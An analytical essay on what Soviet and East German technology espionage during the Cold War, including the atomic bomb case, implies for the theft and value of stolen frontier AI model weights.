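# What Cold War technology theft implies for protecting the weights of frontier AI models

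## Model weights and the Soviet effort to collect Western technology

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. The companies that build frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, generally keep the weights private. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, nonetheless counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and the leak could not be reversed. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND treats theft by a foreign state as something developers need to plan for.

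During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies ran a large programme to obtain Western designs, documents and machines. Western governments tried to guard the technology, embargo it and sometimes tamper with what the thieves took. This history is relevant to how much a thief would gain from stealing model weights and what would determine whether the thief could use them.

### What a weights file contains

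Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these numbers automatically, starting from arbitrary values. It feeds the model examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, measures how far the model's prediction was from the right answer, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the numbers encode patterns in the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model, whose first layers might detect edges and whose deeper layers might detect faces. Developers then train the model further, in rounds known as post-training, and the results are stored in the same file.

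Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a request one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

Producing the file costs much more. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and company budgets have grown far beyond that. *The finances of AI*, a running collection by the research group Epoch AI, puts the developer Anthropic's spending on processing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals cover the whole company rather than a single model.

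The weights are the product of this spending. RAND points out that anyone who wanted to reproduce them independently would need the compute, the training data and the accumulated improvements in method. Someone who copies the file needs only enough compute for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which might be possible to work out from the file itself. In 2024 the weights of the largest models took up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a portable drive but be hard to move across a company network unnoticed.

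### Weights, insights and outputs

The algorithmic insights behind a model may be worth as much to a thief as its weights. These insights are the techniques and design know-how used to build better models, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads. They help the thief build the next model, whereas the weights provide only the existing one as it was when copied.

The way developers spend their money gives some idea of what insights are worth. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and finding out which ideas work at scale. A competitor who learned which ideas work could in principle skip much of that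 spending. If so, we would expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute budgets on final runs. The share was about 23 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax, which fits, but about 12 percent at another Chinese company, Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 10 percent. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive, which is reasonable given that the data cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

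Insights are also harder to protect. RAND notes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many employees need to know it to do their jobs, whereas very few need read access to the full weights.

A model's outputs are also a target, and a developer that sells access to its model supplies them to its customers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on capability without access to the weights. It is legitimate when the owner agrees. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling models without consent since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies drew billions of tokens from American models, partly through a grey market of intermediaries that hid who was making the requests.

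### How the Soviet Union organised collection

In intelligence work, collection means obtaining documents, samples or equipment, as distinct from using them. The Soviet Union had been collecting Western technology since at least the 1930s, and by the 1970s it had a bureaucracy to do this. The fullest public description of that bureaucracy is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Pentagon published this white paper to argue for better protection of Western technology, so its descriptive language may be exaggerated. Its details about procedure are more useful.

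A request usually began in a design bureau, an office that designed a particular kind of weapon or equipment, inside one of twelve industrial ministries. It then went to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials), a small and powerful group made up largely of defence-industry ministers. The commission's main job was to keep weapons projects on schedule. According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, it ranked requests by how badly a project needed the item and how many other projects could use it. It then compiled them into a national list, with funding of about half a billion roubles a year in the late 1970s.

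The entries were specific. Under one from the mid-1970s, the KGB was to get technical documents on several IBM 370 computers, along with data on their operating system, for the Ministry of the Radio Industry. The material could be no older than 1974, and the entry listed IBM as the source. In another entry, in the most urgent class, three ministries jointly requested memory components for a cruise missile's onboard computer. Most entries listed the firm that had the item, and some listed individual people by name. An entry could also include a spending limit.

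The commission then divided the list among collectors. The KGB's share went to Directorate T, which the Soviet leadership had set up in 1970 within the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. The directorate operated abroad through Line X. By the mid-1980s it had roughly 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them posted abroad. Most of those abroad were trained as scientific specialists and worked under cover as science attachés or trade officials.

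Military intelligence, the GRU, had no comparable specialist branch, but all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad were responsible for scientific collection, and most had technical backgrounds. The GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests from several of the weapons ministries as the KGB did. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed this to bolder methods, a wider choice of cover jobs and a better understanding of what the ministries wanted.

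Both services passed part of their lists to the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. Officers from Poland, Czechoslovakia or East Germany aroused less suspicion than Russians and could travel more freely in some countries, including the United States. The Polish service ran William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, from 1978 to 1981. Moscow paid "liberally" for such help, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), often through economic concessions.

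Civilian bodies also collected technology, mostly in the open. The Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the State Committee for Science and Technology sent people to conferences, arranged exchanges and ordered publications. The State Committee was also the clearing house, processing what came in and tracking how well the industries absorbed it. The ministries themselves evaluated the usefulness of the items they had requested and received, and once a year the commission put the evaluations into a report for the heads of the government and the Communist Party.

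Besides this search for single samples and documents, the Soviet Union ran a second programme to acquire production machinery in bulk. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought microelectronics equipment, computers and machine tools for direct use in factories. Where Western law forbade the sale, they used dummy companies and middlemen who shipped the goods from country to country until the destination was hard to trace.

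### CoCom, détente and the Farewell papers

The law in question was usually based on agreements made in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, where the United States and its allies decided which goods not to sell to Communist countries. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that the West could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons and relied on better technology, so it had to control exports of civilian goods with military uses as well as arms. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and later added Japan and most of NATO. The US Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes it as an informal arrangement with no treaty and no power of enforcement, whose members had to agree unanimously before any of them could sell an embargoed item as an exception. Sweden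 and Switzerland, which both made some of the listed goods, never joined. CoCom dissolved in 1994.

In the 1970s, however, the superpowers pursued détente, a policy of easing tension through arms control, trade and scientific exchange. According to *Duping the Soviets*, a memoir by Weiss, who handled technology exports at the White House, American leaders hoped that trade would give Moscow a stake in stability, while Soviet leaders wanted grain, credits and technology. Soviet delegations began touring American firms and laboratories in 1972. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers to the Soviets in 1974, but American intelligence had few if any sources on how Line X was responding.

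Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB engineer whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell. He spent 1965 to 1970 in Paris obtaining technology, and later worked in Moscow evaluating the material that Line X officers sent home (Oleson, *Farewell Dossier*, 2024). The Moscow job would have given him an unusually good view of the whole programme. In 1980 he contacted a French acquaintance, an electronics executive who had once helped him hide a drunken car crash, and offered his services to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence agency. Weiss credits him with ideological motives, while Oleson thinks frustration with Soviet life and perhaps a grudge against his employer played a part.

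From the spring of 1981 Vetrov handed over some 4,000 documents by Weiss's count, or 4,000 pages by Oleson's. They included reports on what Directorate T had obtained and what it still wanted, and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the documents that July, and the CIA later used the list of what the directorate still wanted to plant faulty goods on its collectors. Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, the investigation uncovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

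Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme therefore rests on one man's photographs of Soviet papers. The American reports of 1982 and 1985 appeared after the US government had the papers and probably draw on them, so their agreement with Weiss is weaker evidence than it seems. However, the papers were internal working documents written for Soviet officials, not Western readers.

### How to test a historical analogy

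Model weights and radar drawings are both valuable secrets, but that alone is a poor reason to expect their theft to have similar results. It is better to identify the mechanism that produced the Cold War result and then check whether it is also present for model weights.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, about 90 percent of the documents that the Soviet programme acquired each year were unclassified. American agencies and their contractors published their work, and public clearing houses indexed it so that anyone could order a copy. Denain and Wu observe that publication also spreads algorithmic insights between AI companies, with some help from rumour. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no need to steal them, but publication does not spread weights that a developer keeps closed. The Soviet figure is therefore a fair guide to how insights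 spread, but it should not be used to judge the security of closed weights.

The same question needs asking of each Cold War case, because weights differ from most of what the Soviet Union collected in at least four respects:

- completeness, or whether the stolen item holds everything that makes it work or leaves part of the knowledge behind with its makers;
- the cost of copying, which for a radar set meant a production line and for a file means storage space;
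- the speed of obsolescence, or how soon the owner's next design makes the stolen one second-rate;
- the need for materials, meaning whatever the thief must have besides the stolen item, such as alloys and machine tools for an aircraft, or chips and electricity for a model.

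## What counts as a successful theft

Writers on Soviet espionage have used the word "success" for four different results, none of which guarantees the next. The first is that the thief obtained the item. The second is that the thief used it, for example by copying a component. The third is that using it saved the thief time or money. The fourth is that those savings changed how far one rival was ahead of the other in technology or military strength.

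The fire-control radar of the American F-18, which tracks a target and directs weapons at it, is one of the few cases with evidence for more than one of these results. Soviet intelligence obtained documents on the radar. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet engineers based the radars of their newest fighters on these documents and borrowed American algorithms and methods of component design. Soviet officials estimated that this saved their aviation and radar industries about five years, along with research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. These savings don't show whether Soviet fighters got closer to American ones, because American designers kept working during those years too.

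For most thefts, the evidence shows that the Soviet Union obtained the technology but not that it used it, and commentators have often claimed more than the evidence supports. The CIA's 1982 paper on Soviet acquisitions includes a table with a column headed "Notable Success", but nearly all the entries are things the Soviet Union had bought or stolen, such as navigation receivers and laser mirrors, with no information on what became of them. Weiss inferred from the number of documents and samples Line X had obtained that Soviet industry was largely basing its research on that of the West. Officials in the Reagan administration went further and argued that the Farewell papers explained how such a faulty economy had managed to match American technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*.

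### What the Soviet Union obtained

The figures on obtaining are the most solid, because the Military-Industrial Commission counted what arrived. During the five-year plan of 1976 to 1980, collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 technical documents in response to the commission's requests, and fully met more than 3,500 of them. The Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of the requests that were fully met, and about 90 percent of the small group that Soviet officials rated most significant. The CIA believed that aircraft designers could in effect order documents on a Western aircraft and receive them within a few months.

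Sources give three different figures for the share of requests that collectors met. Weiss writes that Line X fulfilled two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the rate for the whole programme at about one-third a year, including requests met only in part. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 report on export controls, reports that collectors fully met 50 percent of requests over the five-year plan.

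These figures measure different things. Weiss's figure covers only the KGB's technology arm, whereas the other two cover the entire list, including requests that went to military intelligence, the trade ministry and scientific bodies. The period also matters, because unmet requests usually stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, and each request was equally likely to be met, they would have met 56 percent of an original batch after two years and 70 percent after three. An annual rate of one-third and a cumulative rate of two-thirds could therefore describe the same performance.

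Weiss, writing more than a decade after he read the papers, may also have misremembered a different statistic. His figure is close to the intelligence services' share of fulfilled requests, which was 60 to 70 percent. He gives no basis for his own figure, so the white paper's one-third is safer to quote.

These rates don't measure how valuable the material was. Soviet officials rated only about 5 to 10 percent of the fulfilled requests as most significant to military research. A service could have raised its fulfilment rate considerably by focusing on easy requests, such as those for unclassified documents.

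### What the ministries used and saved

Soviet projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That comes to roughly 15,000 pieces and 80,000 documents over the five years. Much of what the services collected therefore had no recorded use, although a programme that gathers widely to find useful material will always collect some that it can't use.

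"Use" covered a wide range of benefits. According to the white paper, virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year by the early 1980s, benefited from Western technology. It reported that in a typical year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, Western material raised the technical level of several thousand projects and allowed more than a thousand to shorten or skip a phase. It also led to several hundred new projects and changed the technical approach of about a hundred. Most of the projects that benefited were therefore better than they would have been, but not necessarily finished sooner.

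Shortening research did not necessarily mean fielding weapons sooner, either. The white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense says a project could save two years if it was already well advanced and up to five if it was just starting. But it also says the basic time the Soviet Union took to field advanced weapons stayed about the same. Designers seem to have used the time saved to make the weapons more sophisticated. The white paper therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that theft improved Soviet weapons, but little to the claim that it sped up rearmament.

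American analysts had trouble confirming even this much independently. The National Academies panel, which reviewed the intelligence, found that agencies could rarely say with confidence that Western dual-use technology (civilian goods with military applications) had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development. The Soviet officials' own assessments remained the best evidence.

The ministries also recorded savings of about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five-year plan, and the annual amount doubled between 1976 and 1980. The two ministries that saved the most, which built armoured vehicles and aircraft, together recorded almost half a billion roubles. The Office of the Secretary of Defense converted that sum into $800 million of equivalent research, or more than 100,000 person-years of work.

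In 1980 the ministries recorded savings of about 400 million roubles, less than the commission's yearly fund of roughly half a billion. The programme did not necessarily lose money, because the fund was a reserve that collectors may not have spent in full, and the savings covered only some of the acquisitions. But it is hard to argue from these accounts that theft provided research almost for free.

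Officials also had reason to exaggerate, since each ministry was grading its own requests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make their role look larger. The headquarters of the collecting services received copies of the commission's annual report, and a high total made everyone who contributed to it look better.

The economist Hanson, who read some of the Soviet espionage files in the mid-1980s, describes a wider incentive in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*. Soviet enterprises were eager for foreign machinery because domestic suppliers delivered late and cared little about quality. Cost did not restrain them, because once an input was in the plan, so was the money to pay for it. Hanson makes this point about legal imports, but it probably applies to stolen goods as well. A ministry that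 did not pay for its samples from its own budget had little reason to report that they were useless, and a good report would support its next request.

The total also errs in the other direction, because the ministries counted salaries, bonuses and sometimes cancelled tests but left out capital costs such as laboratories and equipment. The Office of the Secretary of Defense therefore considers the total conservative. Nobody has shown which error is larger. The Pentagon commissioned a separate study, published in 1985, to estimate how much the Soviet Union had saved and how much the West would have to spend in response. The National Academies panel and the outside experts it consulted found both the method and the conclusions unconvincing.

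### Whether the gap narrowed

The two American government papers link Soviet collection to the military balance. In 1982 the CIA warned that Soviet weapons built with the help of Western technology were eroding the West's technical superiority. The 1985 white paper goes further, stating that the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. The CIA may have written the 1985 paper too. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*. He wrote that the paper did not identify the organisation that had prepared it, but that the recipient might find its "graphics and style familiar".

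Two years later, the National Academies panel reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Soviet Union was on average five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technologies and did not appear to be closing the gap. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The panel agreed that Soviet weapons in the field were often as modern as Western ones, because Moscow put great effort into building and deploying them and Western weapons often lagged behind the technology already on sale to civilians. Comparing weapons in service would therefore show a smaller gap than comparing factories and laboratories.

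The gap seems to have persisted in computing, which was near the top of the Soviet list. Weiss puts the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade when Line X began work. He also cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had been 15 years behind. Both are rough estimates, and the difference between them may mean nothing, but they offer little evidence that the theft programme closed the gap.

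Even if the gap stayed constant, theft may have helped the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have fallen further behind a quickly advancing West. The National Academies panel raised the opposite possibility, that dependence on Western equipment, much of it already outdated, had preserved the lag or even widened it. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without the theft, which Soviet sources do not provide.

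### The East German estimate

East Germany is the exception because its security service, the Stasi, left detailed records of what its informants in the West supplied. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used these records for 1970 to 1989 to estimate the economic return to espionage.

Glitz and Meyersson began by assigning the keywords in the Stasi's records to sixteen sectors of the economy, with further categories for keywords that did not fit. Some of the most frequent keywords were military technology (12,471 uses), electronics (11,807), microelectronics (9,666) and software (9,645). This let them measure how much stolen information was relevant to each sector and when it arrived.

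They then compared these flows with total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much a sector produces from a given combination of labour and capital. In the standard textbook form it is

A = Y / (K^α × L^(1−α)),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the weight given to capital. If an East German factory had the same machines and working hours as a West German one but produced half as much, its TFP would be half as high. Better technology raises TFP, and so does better management. Simply adding machines or workers does not.

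The case for causation comes from comparing sectors. An oil shock or a change of government would have affected the whole East German economy, so it would not easily explain why some sectors caught up more than others. Glitz and Meyersson found that the flow of stolen information significantly narrowed a sector's productivity gap with the same sector in West Germany. According to a summary of the study by ITIF (2022), an American think tank, increasing the flow by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the flows varied, reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

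Investment could have produced the gains, since East German planners may have directed both spies and investment to the same sectors. But the study also found that relatively few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the return. This makes the investment explanation less likely, because if espionage had merely accompanied investment, there would be less reason to expect the quality of the information to matter so much. The finding doesn't rule that explanation out, since the Stasi could have assigned its best informants to the best-funded industries.

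The finding about quality fits the Soviet officials' view that only 5 to 10 percent of fulfilled requests were highly significant. The two sources are independent, and both suggest that counting stolen items is a poor way to measure what a thief gained. Returns were also larger in sectors that were already close to the West German level, which is relevant to who can use stolen technology.

The main result is that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. This is a percentage of the ratio, not of the gap between the two countries. For illustration, if East Germany's TFP was 50 percent of West Germany's, it would have been about 43 percent without espionage. If it was 30 percent, it would have been about 26 percent.

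ITIF instead writes that the difference between the two economies would have been more than 13 percent larger. That would be true if East Germany's TFP was exactly half of West Germany's, but if it started at 30 percent of West Germany's, the difference would have grown by only about 6 percent. A 2025 paper on economic espionage overstates the result further, citing the study for the claim that East Germany "kept pace" with West Germany in industrial development. The study found only that the gap was smaller than it would otherwise have been.

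The study is good evidence that a thief can gain economically from espionage, and the effect is large for an intelligence service to have on a whole economy. It does not show that the espionage was worth its full cost. ITIF comments that covert collection produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research. If East German firms cut back their own research because they could use stolen designs, the estimate would include the resulting damage only if it had reduced productivity by 1989.

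### What the victims lost

Glitz and Meyersson measured the thief's gain. The victim's loss could be larger or smaller, and researchers have studied it mainly with recent cases. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal proprietary information from American firms, using court filings, government announcements, news reports and the findings of cybersecurity companies. The thief succeeded in 126 of them, and China was the suspected beneficiary in 129. Most cases involved technology, but some involved business information. In one, an employee of the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave the firm's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

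Kao and Tadepalli then tracked each publicly traded victim against firms in the same industry that had not been targets. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were both about 40 percent lower than the comparison predicted, and the shortfall lasted for up to ten years. A victim could show this shortfall without shrinking if it failed to grow while its competitors expanded.

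Some attempted thefts failed. At the paint company Valspar, a technical director downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a competitor, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. Kao and Tadepalli found no effect on the firms targeted in failed attempts. If thieves simply tended to choose firms that were about to decline, these firms should have declined too. The difference between successful and failed thefts was statistically significant for revenue but not for research spending, so the result for research spending is less certain.

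The check works only if the two groups of firms are otherwise similar. A company that catches a thief in time may be better run than one that does not, and might have done better anyway. Over half of the victims were also among the three largest listed firms in their narrow industry, and leading firms often lose ground for reasons unrelated to theft. Kao and Tadepalli tested for this and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the losses.

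The fall in revenue was concentrated among firms that claimed above-median damages, which suggests that the theft of a critical technology matters far more than most other thefts. The fall was also largest in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that a stolen technology in a fast-moving industry would soon have become obsolete anyway, so losing it costs the owner less.

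Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that the thieves gained as much as the victims lost. They could not measure the thieves' gains directly, because the suspected beneficiary was a listed company in only 27 cases, so they looked at exports. In their December 2025 draft, American exports in targeted sectors were 60 percent lower ten years after the first theft. Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. In a revised draft of March 2026, they reduced the American figure to 40 percent and still found no evidence that China had gained international market share. World exports in these sectors fell by about 10 percent in both versions.

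The export results are weaker than those for individual firms, as the revision from 60 to 40 percent suggests. Chinese exports also rose in sectors where the theft had failed, so they were probably rising for reasons unrelated to espionage, and it is hard to say what they would have been without the theft. Exports are also an incomplete measure of benefit. A Chinese company that used a stolen design to replace American imports at home, or to supply the Chinese military, might gain a great deal without exporting anything.

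A victim can still lose more than a thief gains. A competitor that copies a product can force its price down, and much of what the victim loses then goes to customers. Lower profits may also lead the victim to cut research that nobody else will do. A thief may take something that it cannot exploit well, while the owner still loses the advantage of being the only supplier.

Kao and Tadepalli could count only thefts that someone discovered and disclosed, which limits all of these findings. They describe their cases as the tip of the iceberg and warn that the typical theft may be very different. Disclosed thefts are probably more serious than average, since companies and prosecutors have less reason to pursue minor losses. If so, the average theft does less harm than the 40 percent figure suggests. But if some of the comparison firms were also victims without knowing it, their losses would make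 the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was.

### Which kind of success matters for weights

The Soviet rates of use are a poor guide to model weights. Soviet ministries made no recorded use of four-fifths of the documents, but most documents describe only part of a technology. A weights file is the trained model itself, so a thief with the chips to run it is much closer to using what was stolen than a thief with a set of radar drawings was. A single theft could be enough for some dangers, because a group that wants a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon does not need to overtake anyone.

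A developer will also care about its own losses, and the findings on victims are mixed. AI companies spend heavily on research and replace their models quickly, which should limit the harm from the theft of any one model. But frontier model weights are the kind of critical technology whose theft did the most damage in Kao and Tadepalli's data. A developer could lose a lot of revenue to a competitor that sold access to the stolen model cheaply, even if the competitor made little profit.

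In a rivalry between states, the most useful thing to estimate about a theft is the time it saves, meaning how much earlier the thief reaches a capability than it would have otherwise. A country that was a month away from building an equivalent model gains about a month, however secret the weights were and however much they cost to produce. The effect on the balance between the two states also depends on what the thief does with its head start and how fast the owner develops better models. People who think stolen weights would be decisive disagree about both with people who think the weights would soon lose their value, but both sides need an estimate of the time saved to make their case.

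## How much time a stolen design saves: the atomic bomb

Records can show when a thief reached a capability, but to work out the time saved, historians also have to estimate when the thief would have reached it without the theft. The Soviet atomic bomb is a good case for studying how they do this. Spies gave Moscow the design of an American bomb, Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949, and Russian archives have since revealed much of what happened in between.

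### A model with two tracks

An atomic bomb needs a design and fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Suppose a country works on both at once, and the design takes D years and the material M years. The bomb is ready after the longer of the two:

T = max(D, M)

If a spy supplies the design, the country needs only d years to check it and prepare to build it. The time saved is then

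max(D, M) − max(d, M).

With D = 5, M = 4 and d = 1, the theft removes four years of design work but brings the bomb forward by only one year, from year five to year four. If the material takes six years, stealing the design saves no time, because the country has to wait six years for the plutonium either way.

Spies can also shorten M by passing on production methods or warning of dead ends. The table uses an assumed cut in the material track from six years to four and a half.

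| What the spies supply | Design ready (years) | Material ready (years) | Bomb ready (years) | Time saved (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Design only | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Production methods only | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The design saves no time by itself here, but it saves an extra half-year for a country that also has the production methods. It is therefore a mistake to estimate the time saved by each stolen item separately and add up the results.

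The model also assumes that everyone knows how long each track will take. Suppose instead that M is four years and D is equally likely to be two years or eight. Without the theft, the project takes either four years or eight, an average of six. A stolen design that takes a year to check cuts that to four, saving two years on average, mostly by removing the risk of a long delay. Using the average D of five years would put the saving at only one year.

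### What the spies passed on

The most important spies were two physicists at Los Alamos, the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist, arrived there in 1944 with the British team. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American, offered to spy for the Soviet Union that year.

Both described implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Fuchs also supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet project. A simpler, gun-type design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. This design does not work with plutonium, because some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and would set off the reaction too early.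 Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that this problem was completely new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to examine.

The spies also reported on production. Fuchs and Hall described ways to separate uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. Russell McNutt, an engineer, provided plans of the separation plant at Oak Ridge, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May passed on tiny samples of uranium and data about a Canadian reactor. In all, Moscow received about 10,000 pages of technical material. The list of spies may still be incomplete, since historians identified Oscar Seborer, a fourth spy at Los Alamos, only in 2019. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) quotes an associate who said Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but it is unclear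 what he supplied.

### How Kurchatov and Beria used the material

The first important stolen document did little to help the Soviet Union for a year. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible and would take two or three years. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report to make the Soviet Union waste money. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), the project's main laboratory still had only 100 staff in 1944, including support workers.

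The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, saw the British report in late 1942 and realised that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. He was well placed to judge because two of his colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated in 1941 that a uranium bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

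Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in seminars, and physicists then did the work themselves. Many of them credited him with remarkable intuition. Having them do the work was slower than handing out the documents, but it gave him an independent check on what the spies had reported.

Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 he set up a committee under Beria with first claim on the country's resources. Kurchatov and Khariton, who became the chief bomb designer, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. Khariton later told Holloway that they did so because they were under pressure to work quickly. The Americans had already exploded a bomb of this design, and two spies had described the design independently, which made it less likely to be a trap.

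Beria also used what he knew of the American project to check his own scientists. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American test whether the explosion had looked the same. He also kept his designers from improving the first bomb, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. A copy was useful to him partly because he could check it against the American original without understanding the physics.

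All this checking took time. According to Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian weapons laboratory where the designers worked, they detonated more than 100 tons of explosives in developing the first bomb. In the model, d was well above zero.

Stolen material could also point researchers in the wrong direction, since unfinished research may contain mistakes. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an account of early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two teams to study the problem. Zeldovich's team received the intelligence, but the design it described proved unworkable, as the Americans also discovered. The other team did not see it, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, came up with a different design that the Soviet Union successfully tested in 1953. The intelligence was still useful because it prompted the Soviet work.

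### Why uranium and reactors set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. Its mines had produced 2 tons of ore concentrate in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. By Chernyshev's figures, the experimental reactor needed nearly 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and the first production reactor, which made plutonium for the bomb, needed another 150 tons. The United States was trying to keep foreign uranium out of Soviet hands, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed to control 90 percent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium.

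In 1945 Khariton helped find about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Holloway, Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this find saved a year in building the first reactor. In Chernyshev's version of the remark, it saved "several years". Because these accounts of a single shipment differ so much, we should be cautious about the participants' estimates of how much time espionage saved overall.

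By 1949 about 73 percent of the Soviet Union's natural uranium had come from Germany and Czechoslovakia. More than 600,000 people were working on the bomb project in 1951, according to official figures, and about half of them were looking for or mining uranium.

The remaining steps followed one another closely. The experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the production reactor in June 1948. A plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel opened in December 1948 and sent its first product in February 1949 to the metalworks, which made the bomb's plutonium parts in August. The bomb was tested on 29 August, two years later than Kurchatov's original target. Holloway says problems shut the production reactor for a year, but only 14 months passed between its start and the test, so the shutdown was probably shorter. Any long stoppage would still have delayed the bomb.

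The Soviet Union tested its bomb within weeks of finishing the plutonium parts, so once it had the American design, producing the plutonium almost certainly took longer than the design work. The time saved therefore depends on how much longer the plutonium would have taken without espionage, and on whether the Soviet Union's own design would have been ready by August 1949.

Espionage probably did shorten the time needed to produce fissile material. In 1943, after learning that the Americans had a working reactor, Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium. This choice turned out well because the Soviet plants for enriching uranium had serious problems. Holloway says they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, while Chernyshev dates the first product to November 1949, which was also too late for the first test. The Soviet Union had stolen information about enrichment too, but it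 still had to solve the engineering problems.

In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that outlined the main production methods and the problems engineers had to solve. A Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Any estimate of what the spies contributed has to assume that Soviet engineers would have had the report anyway.

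The Smyth Report did not describe implosion, so the stolen design may have saved more time there. Without the spies, Soviet physicists might have discovered the problem of spontaneous fission only after their own reactor had made some plutonium, in 1947 or later. Los Alamos took about a year from discovering the problem in 1944 to testing an implosion bomb. If the smaller Soviet team had needed two to four years, it would have had a design between 1949 and 1951, and the theft would have saved between zero and about two years. These figures are guesses, since the time saved depends on a design effort that never took place.

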